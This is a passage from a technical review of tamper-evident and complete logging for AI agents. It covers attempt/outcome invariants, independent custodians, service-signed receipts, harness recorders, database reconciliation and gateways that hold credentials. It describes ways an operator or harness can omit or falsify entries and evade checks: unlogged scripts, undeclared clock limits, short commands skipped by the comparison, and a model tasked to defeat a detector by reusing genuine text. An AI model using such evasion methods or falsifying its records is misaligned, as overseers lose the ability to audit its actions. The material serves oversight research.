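The *HANSARD* design therefore numbers events at the points where the agent interacts with the rest of the system, namely each model call, tool call, message to another agent, write to memory and delegation. This makes it less likely that an action is accidentally lost before it is numbered. It constrains the operator only if the operator does not control the recorders at those points.

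*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), the parent document of the refusal draft, combines sequential identifiers with inclusion and consistency proofs. A summary table presents Merkle tree proofs as the answer to the completeness gap. That claim is too strong, because the proofs cover only submitted records.

The end of a log needs protection beyond a hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues deleted an event at each of ten positions in a 10,000-event log, and the hash chain alone detected every deletion except that of the final event. Committing each batch of events as a whole made that deletion detectable too.

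Sequence numbers also don't show why a log has stopped receiving entries. If the last entry is from 14:00 and it is now 17:00, the agent may have been idle or somebody may have switched off the recorder. A heartbeat, a short signed message that the recorder issues at regular intervals even when nothing has happened, distinguishes the two cases. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a component that must sign an agent's calls to outside services and also emits a heartbeat. An administrator who stops the component leaves a provable gap.

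Heartbeats have to reach an outsider on schedule. Otherwise, an operator that holds the signing key can produce the missing ones afterwards. Even then, a regular heartbeat shows only that the recorder was running, not that every action went through it. *Agent Authenticator* makes a related distinction in its records by labeling local actions, such as file edits, as reported by the runtime, because the agent's own harness supplied the information.

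### Attempts paired with outcomes

An operator can also commit itself earlier by writing log entries sooner. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that calls for recording each event as it happens rather than reconstructing it when the workflow ends. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that intercepts each action before it runs, decides whether to allow it, and issues a tamper-evident receipt covering the action, its context, the decision and the outcome. If the operator also registers the attempt with an outsider before the agent acts, it commits itself before it knows how the action will turn out.

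It matters that an action is declared before it happens, and an ordinary transparency log does not ensure this. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) treats advance declaration as a separate problem and covers only records made afterwards. Hood also argues that an agent cannot omit events from its own trail because the platform that runs the log decides what to commit. That argument does not hold if the platform is the suspect, since the platform could then choose what to leave out. Hood does acknowledge that a compromised log operator could refuse to commit valid statements.

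Kamimura's refusal draft pairs an entry made beforehand with one made afterwards. It builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF architecture. In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The draft's motivating case is the chatbot Grok, which produced millions of harmful images in January 2026 while its provider claimed that moderation was working. Outsiders could not check how often the system had refused.

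Under the draft, the AI system must create an attempt entry when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. It must then create exactly one outcome entry that refers to the attempt: generated, denied or error. Kamimura calls the resulting balance the completeness invariant. For a day with 1,000 requests it might be:

attempts = generated + denied + errors

1,000 = 700 + 280 + 20

Suppose the operator wants to hide one of the 700 generated images. If the operator removes only the outcome, the log has 1,000 attempts and 999 outcomes, and an auditor can identify the attempt that lacks one. The operator may claim that the request is still in progress, for example awaiting human review, so the check needs a deadline. Kamimura recommends that implementers document how long outcomes should take, which tells the auditor when to stop accepting that explanation.

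If the operator removes the outcome together with its attempt before registering either, the books balance again:

999 = 699 + 280 + 20

The operator could also keep the attempt and record the image as a refusal, which gives 1,000 = 699 + 281 + 20. Kamimura accepts that a recorded refusal establishes only that the issuer claimed a refusal, and when. The invariant therefore checks only whether the operator's records are consistent with each other. Like double-entry bookkeeping, it detects a change to one side that has no matching change on the other.

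Registration removes the first of these options. Once the transparency service has logged all 2,000 statements, an operator that deletes the pair can produce only 1,998, and anyone who compares the two counts will notice. The service does not check the invariant, so an auditor has to check it as well as compare the counts.

Kamimura limits the draft to requests for content, but the pairing would suit agents too, with a proposed tool call as the attempt and "executed", "blocked" or "failed" as the outcome. It would help against careless omissions. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, sometimes rejected a model's reply, for instance because it contained several tool calls, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. These omissions, which were not deliberate, occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model. A harness that logged each reply before checking it would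 have kept those replies.

### From "prevents" to "detectable"

Kamimura narrowed the refusal draft's claim about early entries during 2026. In the January revision, Kamimura wrote that recording the attempt before the safety check "prevents selective logging" in which only safe requests get an entry. That sentence remained in the August revision, but in October Kamimura replaced it with the statement that selective logging becomes detectable among registered attempts, because a verifier can see an attempt without an outcome. Requests with no registered attempt stay hidden.

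Kamimura left every field and rule unchanged, and the earlier revisions already acknowledged elsewhere that a system could bypass logging entirely without detection. The correction was still worth making, since a vendor would have quoted the word "prevents". Even the new sentence needs careful reading, because an operator can create attempts only for safe requests, give each an outcome, and register a log in which no omission is detectable.

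Kamimura narrowed two other claims at the same time. In the August revision, Kamimura called trusted hardware and similar mechanisms necessary for "complete prevention". In the October revision, Kamimura added that such mechanisms do not by themselves establish that every request was logged. Kamimura also no longer calls one set of deployment practices suitable for regulatory compliance, and now warns that following them does not establish compliance.

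In the October revision, Kamimura reports no known outside implementation. VeritasChain, the organisation behind the draft, publishes a proof of concept but no assessment of whether it conforms to the draft's definitions. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence. The invariant follows from simple arithmetic and needs no field trial, but no one has tested whether operators would keep such records properly or whether anyone would check them.

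### An independent custodian for the operator's entries

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an IETF draft from April 2026, applies the same architecture to agents but has an independent evidence custodian store the sealed records. The operator captures each "material action", broadly one with consequences outside the system, converts it into a standard record, redacts it, signs it and submits it. The custodian, which has no financial or operational interest in the agent, adds the record to an append-only chain and returns a signed receipt. Because the custodian holds the signed records, and not only checkpoints as an ordinary log witness does, a record survives if the operator later destroys or withholds its own copy.

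The custodian also admits a record only if its signature is valid, its number is correct, and it contains the fingerprint of the previous record. The operator therefore cannot submit records 57 and 59 and leave out 58.

But the operator normally supplies those numbers. Emirdag allows two arrangements. The operator's capture pipeline can queue the records and number them before submission, or the custodian can number them on arrival. In both arrangements, if the operator omits an action before it is numbered, the sequence shows no gap. Emirdag requires exactly one record for every material action, but the custodian cannot enforce this because it receives records and does not observe actions.

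The draft's submission deadline does not limit an operator's hindsight. The custodian must reject a record unless the operator captured it within 300 seconds of submitting it, but the operator's own pipeline supplies the capture time, and the rules require only that the action came no later than the capture. An operator could therefore think about an action for a week, stamp the record with the current time as its capture time, and submit it within the deadline. To limit hindsight, a deadline would have to run from the action itself, and the custodian has no clock reading for the action.

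The chain makes it awkward to hold back a single entry. Each record must include the fingerprint of the one before, so an operator that wants to review one action and keep its place in the order has to delay all the agent's later records. A busy agent that stops submitting would attract attention, at least from a custodian that expects heartbeats. If the operator lets the later records through, it must leave the action out or add it out of order.

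In the security considerations, Emirdag lists suppression of evidence among the threats that the design addresses, but concedes that an attacker who compromises the capture pipeline can suppress records before they are signed. Emirdag answers that the signing key sits in separate hardware, and that a gap in the record numbers or an anomaly in the timing would still be evidence of suppression. This works against an intruder who removes records after the pipeline has numbered them, but not against one who controls the numbering, because the surviving records get consecutive numbers and the hardware signs whatever reaches it. An operator controls the numbering from the start, without having to compromise anything.

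Emirdag also concedes that an operator and a custodian who collude can fabricate, suppress or alter records undetected, and calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". But an operator can selectively omit actions without the custodian's help. The draft therefore defines a verified record only as one that is intact, in its correct position and signed by the claimed issuer.

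### The same email with every device in place

Suppose the operator in the earlier example adopts all of these measures. Its harness registers an attempt with a custodian before the agent emails the customer list, then registers the outcome a second later. Every minute, the recorder sends a heartbeat and a log witness receives the number of entries.

When the complaint arrives the next morning, the operator can no longer delete the email from the log unnoticed, because the custodian holds both entries and the witness holds the count. If the harness had crashed halfway through, the log would show an attempt with no outcome, and an auditor would know to ask what happened. If somebody had switched off the recorder for an hour to let the agent work unobserved, the heartbeats would have stopped. This improves on the overwritable text file that most agents keep, and it covers the most likely ways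 for an organisation that had not planned a cover-up to lose or remove an entry.

The agent could also send the list through a script that has its own mail password and that the operator never connected to the harness. The harness would register no attempt, so no outcome would be missing. The next logged action would take the next number, and the heartbeats would continue. The custodian and the witness would correctly confirm the log, even though it never contained the email.

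## The case for a second, independent record

The script in that example leaves no trace in the operator's log, but its email still has to pass through a mail server. If another company runs that server and keeps its own delivery record, an auditor who compares that record with the log will find that the log is missing an email. Stronger tamper protection on the log could not have revealed the omission, so supporters of independent records conclude that whether a record can be checked depends on who wrote it.

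Dai and colleagues call a record hearsay if only its writer's word supports it, and evidentiary if someone who was not there can check it without trusting the writer.

The second record has to cover the same actions as the operator's and come from somebody else, but it need not be more detailed. An auditor can then reconcile the two by comparing them in both directions. The operator may have left out an action that appears only in the outside record, and may have invented one that appears only in the log. Zhao and colleagues point out that this tests both completeness and occurrence, but that nothing keeps such a counterpart to an agent's log by default. Under the main proposals, the services an agent calls, a recorder around the harness, or the database the agent reads would keep the second record.

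### Careful reading is a poor substitute

A second record would be unnecessary if a skilled reader could spot a gap in the operator's log. Dai and colleagues tested whether readers can detect such changes, using a larger set than the aider records described earlier. They copied 115 records of coding agents' runs and made one change to each copy by removing a message, rewriting one (turning a failed test into a pass, for example), or adding a fabricated one. They refined the changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one. Three AI models and a panel of twenty people then judged single records without seeing the other version.

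| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered records called altered | Copies with a removed message called altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Omissions were especially hard to detect. DeepSeek flagged records with a missing message about as often as intact ones. Gemini caught most omissions, but only by also flagging two in five of the intact records. Sonnet did best, yet it still accepted about 60% of the records with a missing message.

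The models also overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and state whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported them. The share they labelled as corroborated was too high by 18 percentage points for Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's word alone to decide which parts of a log to trust.

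For now, such readers have only the harness's record, because none of the sixteen frameworks in the audit described earlier has a second writer. The audit covers only frameworks with public source code, so it excludes closed products such as Claude Code.

### Receipts signed by the service

The service that receives the agent's call is an obvious candidate to keep the second record, because it is present when the action happens and often belongs to another company. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) builds a protocol called Sello on this idea. The service signs a receipt for each call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log.

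Figuera separates the owner, on whose behalf the agent acts, from the operator, who runs it. Suppose a company pays a vendor to run an agent that sends email through an outside mail service. The steps are then:

1. The agent calls the mail service and presents an authorisation token. The token contains the company's public encryption key and a list of transparency logs, and its issuer has signed it, so the vendor cannot swap in another key.
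2. The mail service checks the token and sends the email or refuses.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt to the company's key, signs the result with its own key, and submits it to one of the listed logs.
5. Later, the company computes the token's fingerprint and asks the logs for every receipt that carries it. It checks that each receipt is in the log, verifies the service's signature, and decrypts the contents.

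The vendor can still leave the email out of its own log, but it can't remove the receipt or forge a different one, because it lacks the mail service's key. PeerReview achieved something similar by making both machines in an exchange sign commitments, whereas Sello needs only a valid token from the sender.

A receipt contains less information than a log entry would. It holds only a fingerprint of the email, so the company can use it to check a copy that the vendor produces but cannot recover the text from it. If the vendor claims to have lost the email, the company still knows that its agent called the mail service at a certain time and that the call succeeded. The company doesn't know who received the customer list unless the service included that in an optional field.

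Receipts require little processing time and storage. On a laptop with a simulated log, a service needed about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time to create a receipt, and an owner needed about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt takes 467 bytes, whatever the size of the action. Checking 100,000 of them in a batch would take about 32 seconds. Figuera did not measure the delay of submitting receipts to a real public log, but the service can submit them after answering the agent.

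Figuera also plans for stolen keys, since a thief can use a service's signing key to write any date into a receipt. Sello therefore goes by when the log accepted the receipt, and rejects any receipt that arrived after the key was revoked.

Sello has a serious gap when the owner and the operator are the same organisation, as they are when a firm runs its own agents. Only the firm being audited can then decrypt the receipts. An outside auditor can still read the unencrypted part, which shows the token's fingerprint and which service signed. An auditor who knows the token can count the receipts and ask the firm to decrypt each one. But the firm may hold tokens the auditor doesn't know about, and if it issues its own tokens, it also chooses the logs. Figuera sketches an extension, which nobody has built, that would also encrypt each receipt to a regulator's key so that the regulator could read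 it without the owner's help.

If the agent calls no service, there is no receipt, which Figuera calls the most fundamental limitation. An owner who finds an empty log cannot tell whether the agent was idle or acted somewhere that issues no receipts. Figuera suggests that a few designated services could send the owner heartbeats whether or not the agent calls them, so that a missing heartbeat would reveal interference. But regular heartbeats from services, like those from an operator, would not show that every action left a record. Services may also collude with the operator, and none had adopted Sello at the time of writing.

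A receipt may still be written by the operator. Receipts in the format described in the IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) are typically produced by a proxy in front of the tool server. If the operator runs that proxy, the receipt is one more operator record. Figuera compared seven other receipt systems with Sello and credited none with signing by the called service. That seems harsh on Signet, one of the seven, since Figuera also describes its tool server as signing responses with its own key. Newer formats include a profile for AI-agent action receipts from June 2026 and one for "agent action capsules" from July, both listed on the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page. With any of these formats, an auditor should first find out who holds the signing key.

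### When a log returns only some of the receipts

Even when every service does what it should, the owner may not get every receipt. A log that holds twenty receipts for a token may return only ten, just as an agent's operator may hand over only some of its entries. Each of the ten receipts returned will still pass every check.

The owner can also miss a receipt by accident. Rekor, the public log that Sello's first version uses, doesn't index the field that holds the token's fingerprint, so a search may miss receipts that the log contains. Or the owner may search one log when the service submitted the receipt to another.

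Figuera gives three remedies. One is for the log to sign a statement that its answer includes every matching receipt among its first N entries. The answer could still be false, but a service whose receipt is missing could then prove that the log's operator lied by presenting its inclusion proof with the signed answer. This only works if somebody with such a proof learns what the owner was told.

The owner could also download the whole log and search it privately, so the log's operator receives no query that it could answer selectively. Figuera calls this expensive. Ten million receipts of Sello's size would take up less than 5 gigabytes, which is manageable, but a shared public log also contains everyone else's entries.

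Services could also submit each receipt to several independent logs. A dishonest log operator could then hide a receipt only if all the other operators cooperated. This makes more work for the services, and it helps only if the owner queries every log.

Sello's first version implements none of these. It includes a search tool for Rekor, which Figuera says can help find receipts but does not prove that the owner has found them all.

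### A recorder around the harness

A service can record only the calls that reach it. A recorder close to the agent can capture much more, including commands on the agent's own machine. Dai and colleagues built one around two things every harness must do: call the model and act on the computer where it runs. A proxy logs every model request and reply, while the recorder logs every process that starts and every file that changes on the computer. Both streams go into a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public service time-stamps the ledger's latest row.

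Dai and colleagues then ran five coding harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. They modelled eight of the tasks on real production failures and took the other six from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software bugs. They did 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they used on three of the harnesses.

A program compares the harness's record with the ledger piece by piece, where a piece is a passage of the agent's text, the arguments of a tool call, or the output of a tool. It reports an omission when a piece appears only in the ledger, and a fabrication or rewrite when a piece appears only in the record. Each record format needs 15 to 26 lines of rules to split it into pieces, and some formats also need a short list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

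The program found all 28 deliberate falsifications in aider that had passed aider's own hash chain. It also found omissions that nobody had planted, where SWE-agent rejected the model's replies without saving them. Across the 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls are missing from the saved records. SWE-agent sent its rejections to the model, so it had the information but did not save it.

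Such gaps were uncommon elsewhere. The comparison found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

### How well the comparison worked

The harder tests used altered records the program had never seen and gave it only one version of each, as an auditor would have.

| Runs | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
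| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses, added later | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 |

That makes 93 of 95 omissions in total. Five of the 93 depend on a later correction, because the scoring script could not properly read the database that holds one harness's record. Even without those five, the program did far better than any human or model reader, none of which came close without also raising many false alarms.

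On the DeepSeek runs, the check for invented text falsely flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions named in advance. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so it never enters the model side of the ledger. With further exemptions, the check flagged only one record, but Dai and colleagues wrote some of those exemptions after reading the records.

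The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence, because Dai and colleagues had fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. In those runs, the check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions reported gaps in 15 of them, but these were real gaps, left by tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, the check flagged all 199, so the rules were not too lenient to flag anything.

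The program missed five fabrications in the DeepSeek runs, three because they repeated text already in the ledger and two because they were in parts of the record that the rules do not check. In the GPT-5.5 runs, it missed a rewrite of a final tool output that changed a failed test to a pass.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the full rules and asked it to defeat them, over two rounds of 50 records. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed, but the 35 that reused a genuine sentence got through because the program checked only whether the text appeared somewhere in the ledger. A one-line fix written between the rounds caught every attempt in the second.

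Those attacks all added text. Nobody tried omissions chosen to get past the program, but its rules suggest two kinds that it might miss. The program searches the record for each piece of text in the ledger and accepts a single surviving copy, which is how it missed some alterations in the Sonnet runs. If an agent made the same payment twice with identical arguments, a record that listed it once could pass. The program also skips text of fewer than 20 characters, so it would not report the omission of "rm -rf customers", a 16-character command that deletes a folder called customers. A person who read the ledger would still see the deletion.

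Recording only the model's traffic would not have been enough. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues set a harness to report failed tests as passed, both in its own record and to the model. The model side of the ledger then contained the same false result, so the two accounts matched. But the recorder had also logged the test process's exit code, which shows whether the test succeeded. This exposed the false report in all 11 runs where a test failed, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

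An imperfect second record can still greatly change what a clean log is worth. The earlier formula for a clean log used p, the chance of a violation, and q, the chance that the operator would omit it. Let d be the chance that the comparison would reveal the omission. If neither the log nor the comparison shows a violation, the chance that there was one becomes:

pq(1 − d) / (pq(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and q is 100%, a clean log alone provides no evidence against omission, and the estimate stays at 10%. If a comparison that would reveal half of all omissions finds none, the estimate falls to about 5%. If the comparison would reveal 98% of them, the estimate falls to about 0.2%. The recorder achieved roughly 98%, but nobody had chosen those omissions to evade it.

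The recorder also adds little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond to a model call. The ledger needs 1.08 times the space of the records it checks. The tested version used 2.78 times, because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the recorder kept every rewrite.

### When the operator also controls the recorder

In all of these tests, the false reports came from the harness. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest, and they took care to keep the harness away from the ledger. On the GPT-5.5 runs, for example, the harness could reach the outside world only through the logging proxy. But an operator can remove such barriers. It owns the ledger's database, so it can delete rows or disable the recorder before a run. If the operator is dishonest, the ledger is just a second log that the operator controls, and the detection rates above do not apply.

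The company that provides the model keeps its own copy of calls, and this is the evidence that bears on a dishonest operator. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the comparison reached the same findings on all 84 runs when they used the copies in place of the ledger. An auditor who gets these copies directly from the provider could therefore check the model traffic without the operator's ledger.

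In the email example, the provider's copy would contain the tool call the model proposed, including the recipient and the text. If the operator deleted the entry from its log and ledger, the provider's copy would remain as evidence against the operator.

This result is promising but narrow. Nobody had tampered with the ledger, so the test shows that the copies are accurate enough to use, but not that they would catch a dishonest operator. Dai and colleagues also looked up each call by its identification number. An auditor who relied on the operator for those numbers would never learn of a call the operator left out. To find such calls, the auditor would need the provider to list every call from the operator's accounts.

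The copies were not always available, either. Two other harnesses received the model's replies as a stream, and for these the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls (73%). All 426 matched the ledger.

A model provider also sees only what the model proposed and what the harness reported back. If the harness sends the email but reports to the model that sending failed, the provider's record contains the false report. If a separate script sends the email without consulting the model, the provider has no record of it.

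### Reconciliation with a database's own counters

Many databases already count the queries they run, for reasons unrelated to auditing agents. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026), an IETF draft now in its eighth version, uses those counts as the second record. In the draft, an agent reads a database through a gateway, which writes a signed receipt for each access. If the agent bypasses the gateway, or the gateway fails to write a receipt, the database still counts the query.

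The auditor takes a snapshot of the counters at the start and end of a period. Each counter covers one query pattern, such as "read a row from the customers table", with the specific values removed. If any counter is lower at the end than at the start, somebody has reset or altered the counts, and the whole period fails. If only that counter failed, an operator could reset an incriminating counter and still get a clean report on the rest.

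For each counter that rose, the auditor then works out which tables the queries touched and looks for a receipt that names them. The auditor also checks for receipts that name tables with no activity. Each item gets one of five outcomes. The following example shows them for an invented period from 9:00 to 11:00.

| What the two records hold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Queries on "customers" rose by 6, and a receipt from 9:40 names that table | Matched |
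| Queries on "payroll" rose by 2, and no receipt names it | Observed without receipt |
| A receipt from 10:15 names "orders", but the counters show no activity there | Receipted without observation |
| The database ran routine maintenance queries, which the operator's rules remove from the comparison | Excluded |
| Queries on "invoices" rose by 1, and the only receipt that names it is from 8:59:57 | Indeterminate |

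"Observed without receipt" is the outcome that would reveal a selective omission, but Doğru forbids presenting it as proof of a breach or intent. A crashed receipt writer produces the same result as an agent that avoided the gateway.

The comparison matches tables rather than individual queries, because one request to the gateway may legitimately cause several database queries. In the first row of the table, the single receipt may account for all six queries on "customers", or the agent may have made some of them without a receipt. Doğru therefore says that a clean result does not establish that every query had a receipt. The method is good at finding a table that the agent read without any receipts, but much weaker at catching an operator that omits one of a table's ten receipts.

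### The three-second accusation

The "invoices" row reflects a real error. The database's clock dates the snapshots, but the gateway's clock dates the receipts. If the gateway's clock is three seconds behind, the receipt for a query made just after 9:00 shows a time just before 9:00 and falls outside the period. An early version of Doğru's tool compared the times exactly, so a three-second difference in a two-hour period made it report that something had bypassed the gateway. A reviewer on the IETF working group's mailing list spotted the problem. Smaller differences are more dangerous in practice, because people who read the report are unlikely to suspect the clocks.

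Under Doğru's current rule, such an item is indeterminate unless the operator has declared how far apart the two clocks may be. If the declared limit is one second, a difference between the clocks can't account for a three-second gap, so the item becomes "observed without receipt".

The correction created a new loophole. An adversarial review of the tool found that a receipt from the previous day, 23 hours outside the period, could turn a real absence into an indeterminate result, which the tool suggested might be due to clock error. The tool no longer suggests this when the gap is longer than the period, but the result is still indeterminate if no limit is declared. An operator with something to hide therefore benefits from not declaring a limit, and an auditor should treat an undeclared limit as a reason to ask questions. Doğru at least forbids including indeterminate items in a coverage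 percentage, where they would be easy to overlook.

### Why the operator's own declarations limit the result

The gateway cannot measure how many database queries one request should cause, since that depends on other software between the gateway and the database. The operator therefore has to declare the number in a document that Doğru calls a mapping profile. The profile also states the limit on clock differences and the rules for excluding activity.

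Declaring too high a limit on queries per request can hide queries that have no receipt. Suppose each request causes two queries, but the operator declares that it may cause up to ten. Three receipts could then account for 30 queries when their requests caused only six, which leaves room for 24 queries with no receipt. An exclusion rule can hide even more, because a rule that removes the queries an auditor most wants to see looks much the same as one that removes maintenance queries, and verifies in the same way.

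Doğru accepts that no comparison can be stronger than the declarations it relies on. To make those declarations visible, the draft requires the result to include a fingerprint of the profile, the number of excluded items, the rule that removed each one, and whether each limit was measured or merely declared. An auditor can then see what the result depends on, and an operator that registers its profiles with an outside log cannot quietly loosen them later. The auditor must still judge whether each limit is reasonable.

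The draft's wording has also become more modest, much as Kamimura's did. Earlier versions described a clean comparison as "covered", but the current one uses "no exceptions", which means only that the comparison left no item open.

The only implementation so far is Conarium, an open-source gateway that has run at a single site since July 2026. Doğru reports tests of the tool's behavior, but not how many missing receipts it has found in use.

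As with the recorder, the main weakness is that the same organisation often runs both the gateway and the database. An administrator who can suppress the database's counters can make the two records agree. Doğru says that assurance against such an operator needs an activity counter that the operator cannot write to. A database hosted by another company would come closer to that, provided the operator has no permission to edit or reset its statistics.

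## The case for making unlogged actions impossible or void

Reconciliation reveals a missing entry only after the action has taken effect. The alternative is to build the system so that an unlogged action either cannot happen or has no effect. It cannot happen if the component that carries out actions records each one first. It has no effect if the recipient rejects any action that arrives without proof of a log entry.

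People who take this position can accept the impossibility proof of Zhao and colleagues. The proof depends on a second possible world that has an extra action but the same independent records. If every action had to pass through a gateway that recorded it, no such world would be possible.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a checkpoint that nothing can bypass comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a legitimate user who writes a program to get at other people's files. Teams hired to break into such systems had always succeeded, but Anderson points out that a failed attempt would have proved little, because the team might have missed a flaw, just as someone who searches a log and finds no omissions might have missed one.

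Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, must run on every such attempt, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write anything, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. Counting the operating system itself as the monitor would not have helped, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse, and people had repeatedly broken into it.

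The second requirement is now better known as complete mediation, its name in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list of design principles. There it means that every access to an object must be checked. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends it to every step of an agent's reasoning loop.

Anderson's monitor only decides whether to allow an access. To prevent omissions, it must also write a log entry before it allows anything. A bigger difference is that the Air Force owned the monitor and suspected the users. Anderson wanted cleared staff to write the security code in a secure environment, because a single hidden "trap door" could suspend the controls. The operator of an AI agent, who is the suspect here, normally installs the monitor.

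### A gateway that alone holds the credentials

An agent needs a credential, such as a password or an access key, for most of what it does outside its own machine. If only a gateway holds the mail password, the agent's email goes out like this:

1. The agent asks the gateway to send the customer list to an outside address.
2. The gateway checks the request against the operator's policy.
3. It writes an entry with the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and waits for confirmation that the entry is in storage.
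4. It logs in to the mail server with the password and sends the email.
5. It records the outcome.

A crash between steps 3 and 4 leaves only a record of an attempt without an outcome, and if the storage fails, the email stays where it is. But every fault in the recorder also stops the agent.

*aiAuthZ* has a gateway of this kind. An agent can bypass it by using tools that aren't routed through it, and *aiAuthZ* offers three ways to close this gap. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration for built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only way out is the gateway. The strongest keeps every secret on the gateway, so the agent refers to a password by a placeholder and the gateway fills in the real one after authorising the call.

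Either of the stronger measures would have stopped the script that sent the customer list in the earlier example, if it ran on the agent's machine. But that script had its own mail password, which somebody at the operator must have given it. Even if a gateway keeps its own credentials from the agent, the operator can still create new ones.

The wait in step 3 is important but easy to leave out. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* measured a ledger to which several processes wrote at once. The ledger silently lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight, though nobody was trying to hide anything. A gateway that sends the email without checking that its entry was saved can therefore leave many accidental gaps in its log, and a dishonest operator could pass off a deliberate omission as one of them.

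Common agent software falls short of this design. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined four widely used agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all four enforce file access at the same privilege level they use to process input. That fails Anderson's first requirement, because anything that takes over the input processing can also reach the controls.

### Records "complete by construction"

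Some recent designs promise a record that is complete because of how the system is built. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, prove a version of this promise from stated conditions. In their design, a Gateway decides whether to allow an action, an Effector carries it out, and a Recorder seals the entries. The conditions come down to three:

- Only the Effector's credentials can make a lasting change inside a declared boundary.
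- Before each change, the Effector sends an event to the Recorder and waits for a sealed acknowledgement.
- Nobody has compromised the Recorder's signing key.

Every lasting change inside the boundary therefore has an earlier log entry, because the change has to go through the Effector, the Effector waits for the acknowledgement, and nobody can forge one. The proof is correct, but it relies almost entirely on the first condition. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a leaked credential breaks that condition.

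They carry that weakness into their main theorem, which limits an attacker's chance of getting a bad run past the checker. If the signatures and hash functions are sound, the limit is:

chance ≤ negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

Here ε_tc is the chance that an action inside the boundary leaves no entry. The other two terms cover undeclared inputs and faulty clocks. Rhodes and Kang say that these terms measure how reliably someone runs the system, not the strength of the cryptography. For an honest firm, ε_tc might be one in a thousand, because somebody occasionally mislays a key. An operator that keeps a second key can raise ε_tc to 1 for an action it wants to hide, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about that action.

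The boundary is also something the operator declares, so an operator can leave email outside it. Rhodes and Kang want to establish that every lasting change and every external effect has a log entry, but their proof covers only lasting changes. The argument extends easily to email if only the Effector can log in to the mail server.

Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on 10,000 runs in which a write had skipped the Gateway, and on another 10,000 in which someone had altered the trace. The checker rejected all of them and accepted every unaltered run. It caught the bypasses because each trace contained a write with no matching Gateway decision. It could not have detected a write that never entered the trace. Rhodes and Kang leave realistic tests of leaked credentials for a later paper. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, so speed is a weak objection.

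Other designs make this promise with less proof. Tallam argues from the system's structure, without a formal proof, that every decision produces a complete, tamper-evident record. This covers only decisions, so an action that never reaches the component that makes them leaves no record. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts its gateway in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, so the agent cannot touch the gateway's memory or use the host's services without going through it. The gateway records every decision afterwards, in a buffer that holds about 30,000 records and moves the oldest to storage later. A crash could therefore lose recent entries for actions that did happen.

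With any of these designs, an auditor needs to know who runs the gateway and what else can act. Errico lists four places to intercept an agent's actions: a gateway for the tool protocol, the code library around the agent, the kernel, and integration with a vendor's product. An operator that hosts its own agent controls the first three. This control helps against a misbehaving agent, because the operator wants the gateway to work. But a kernel gateway constrains the operator only as long as the administrator leaves it switched on.

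A gateway is better if another company runs it. If a payment firm holds the only key to the operator's account with the firm, the operator cannot pay from that account without going through the firm's gateway. The operator may still have an account elsewhere.

### What an attested recorder proves

Special hardware can partly replace the outside company. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area, enforced by hardware, in which a program can run without the machine's administrator reading or changing it. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program that is. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use it to show that an agent's reply went through a particular safety filter. The procedure is:

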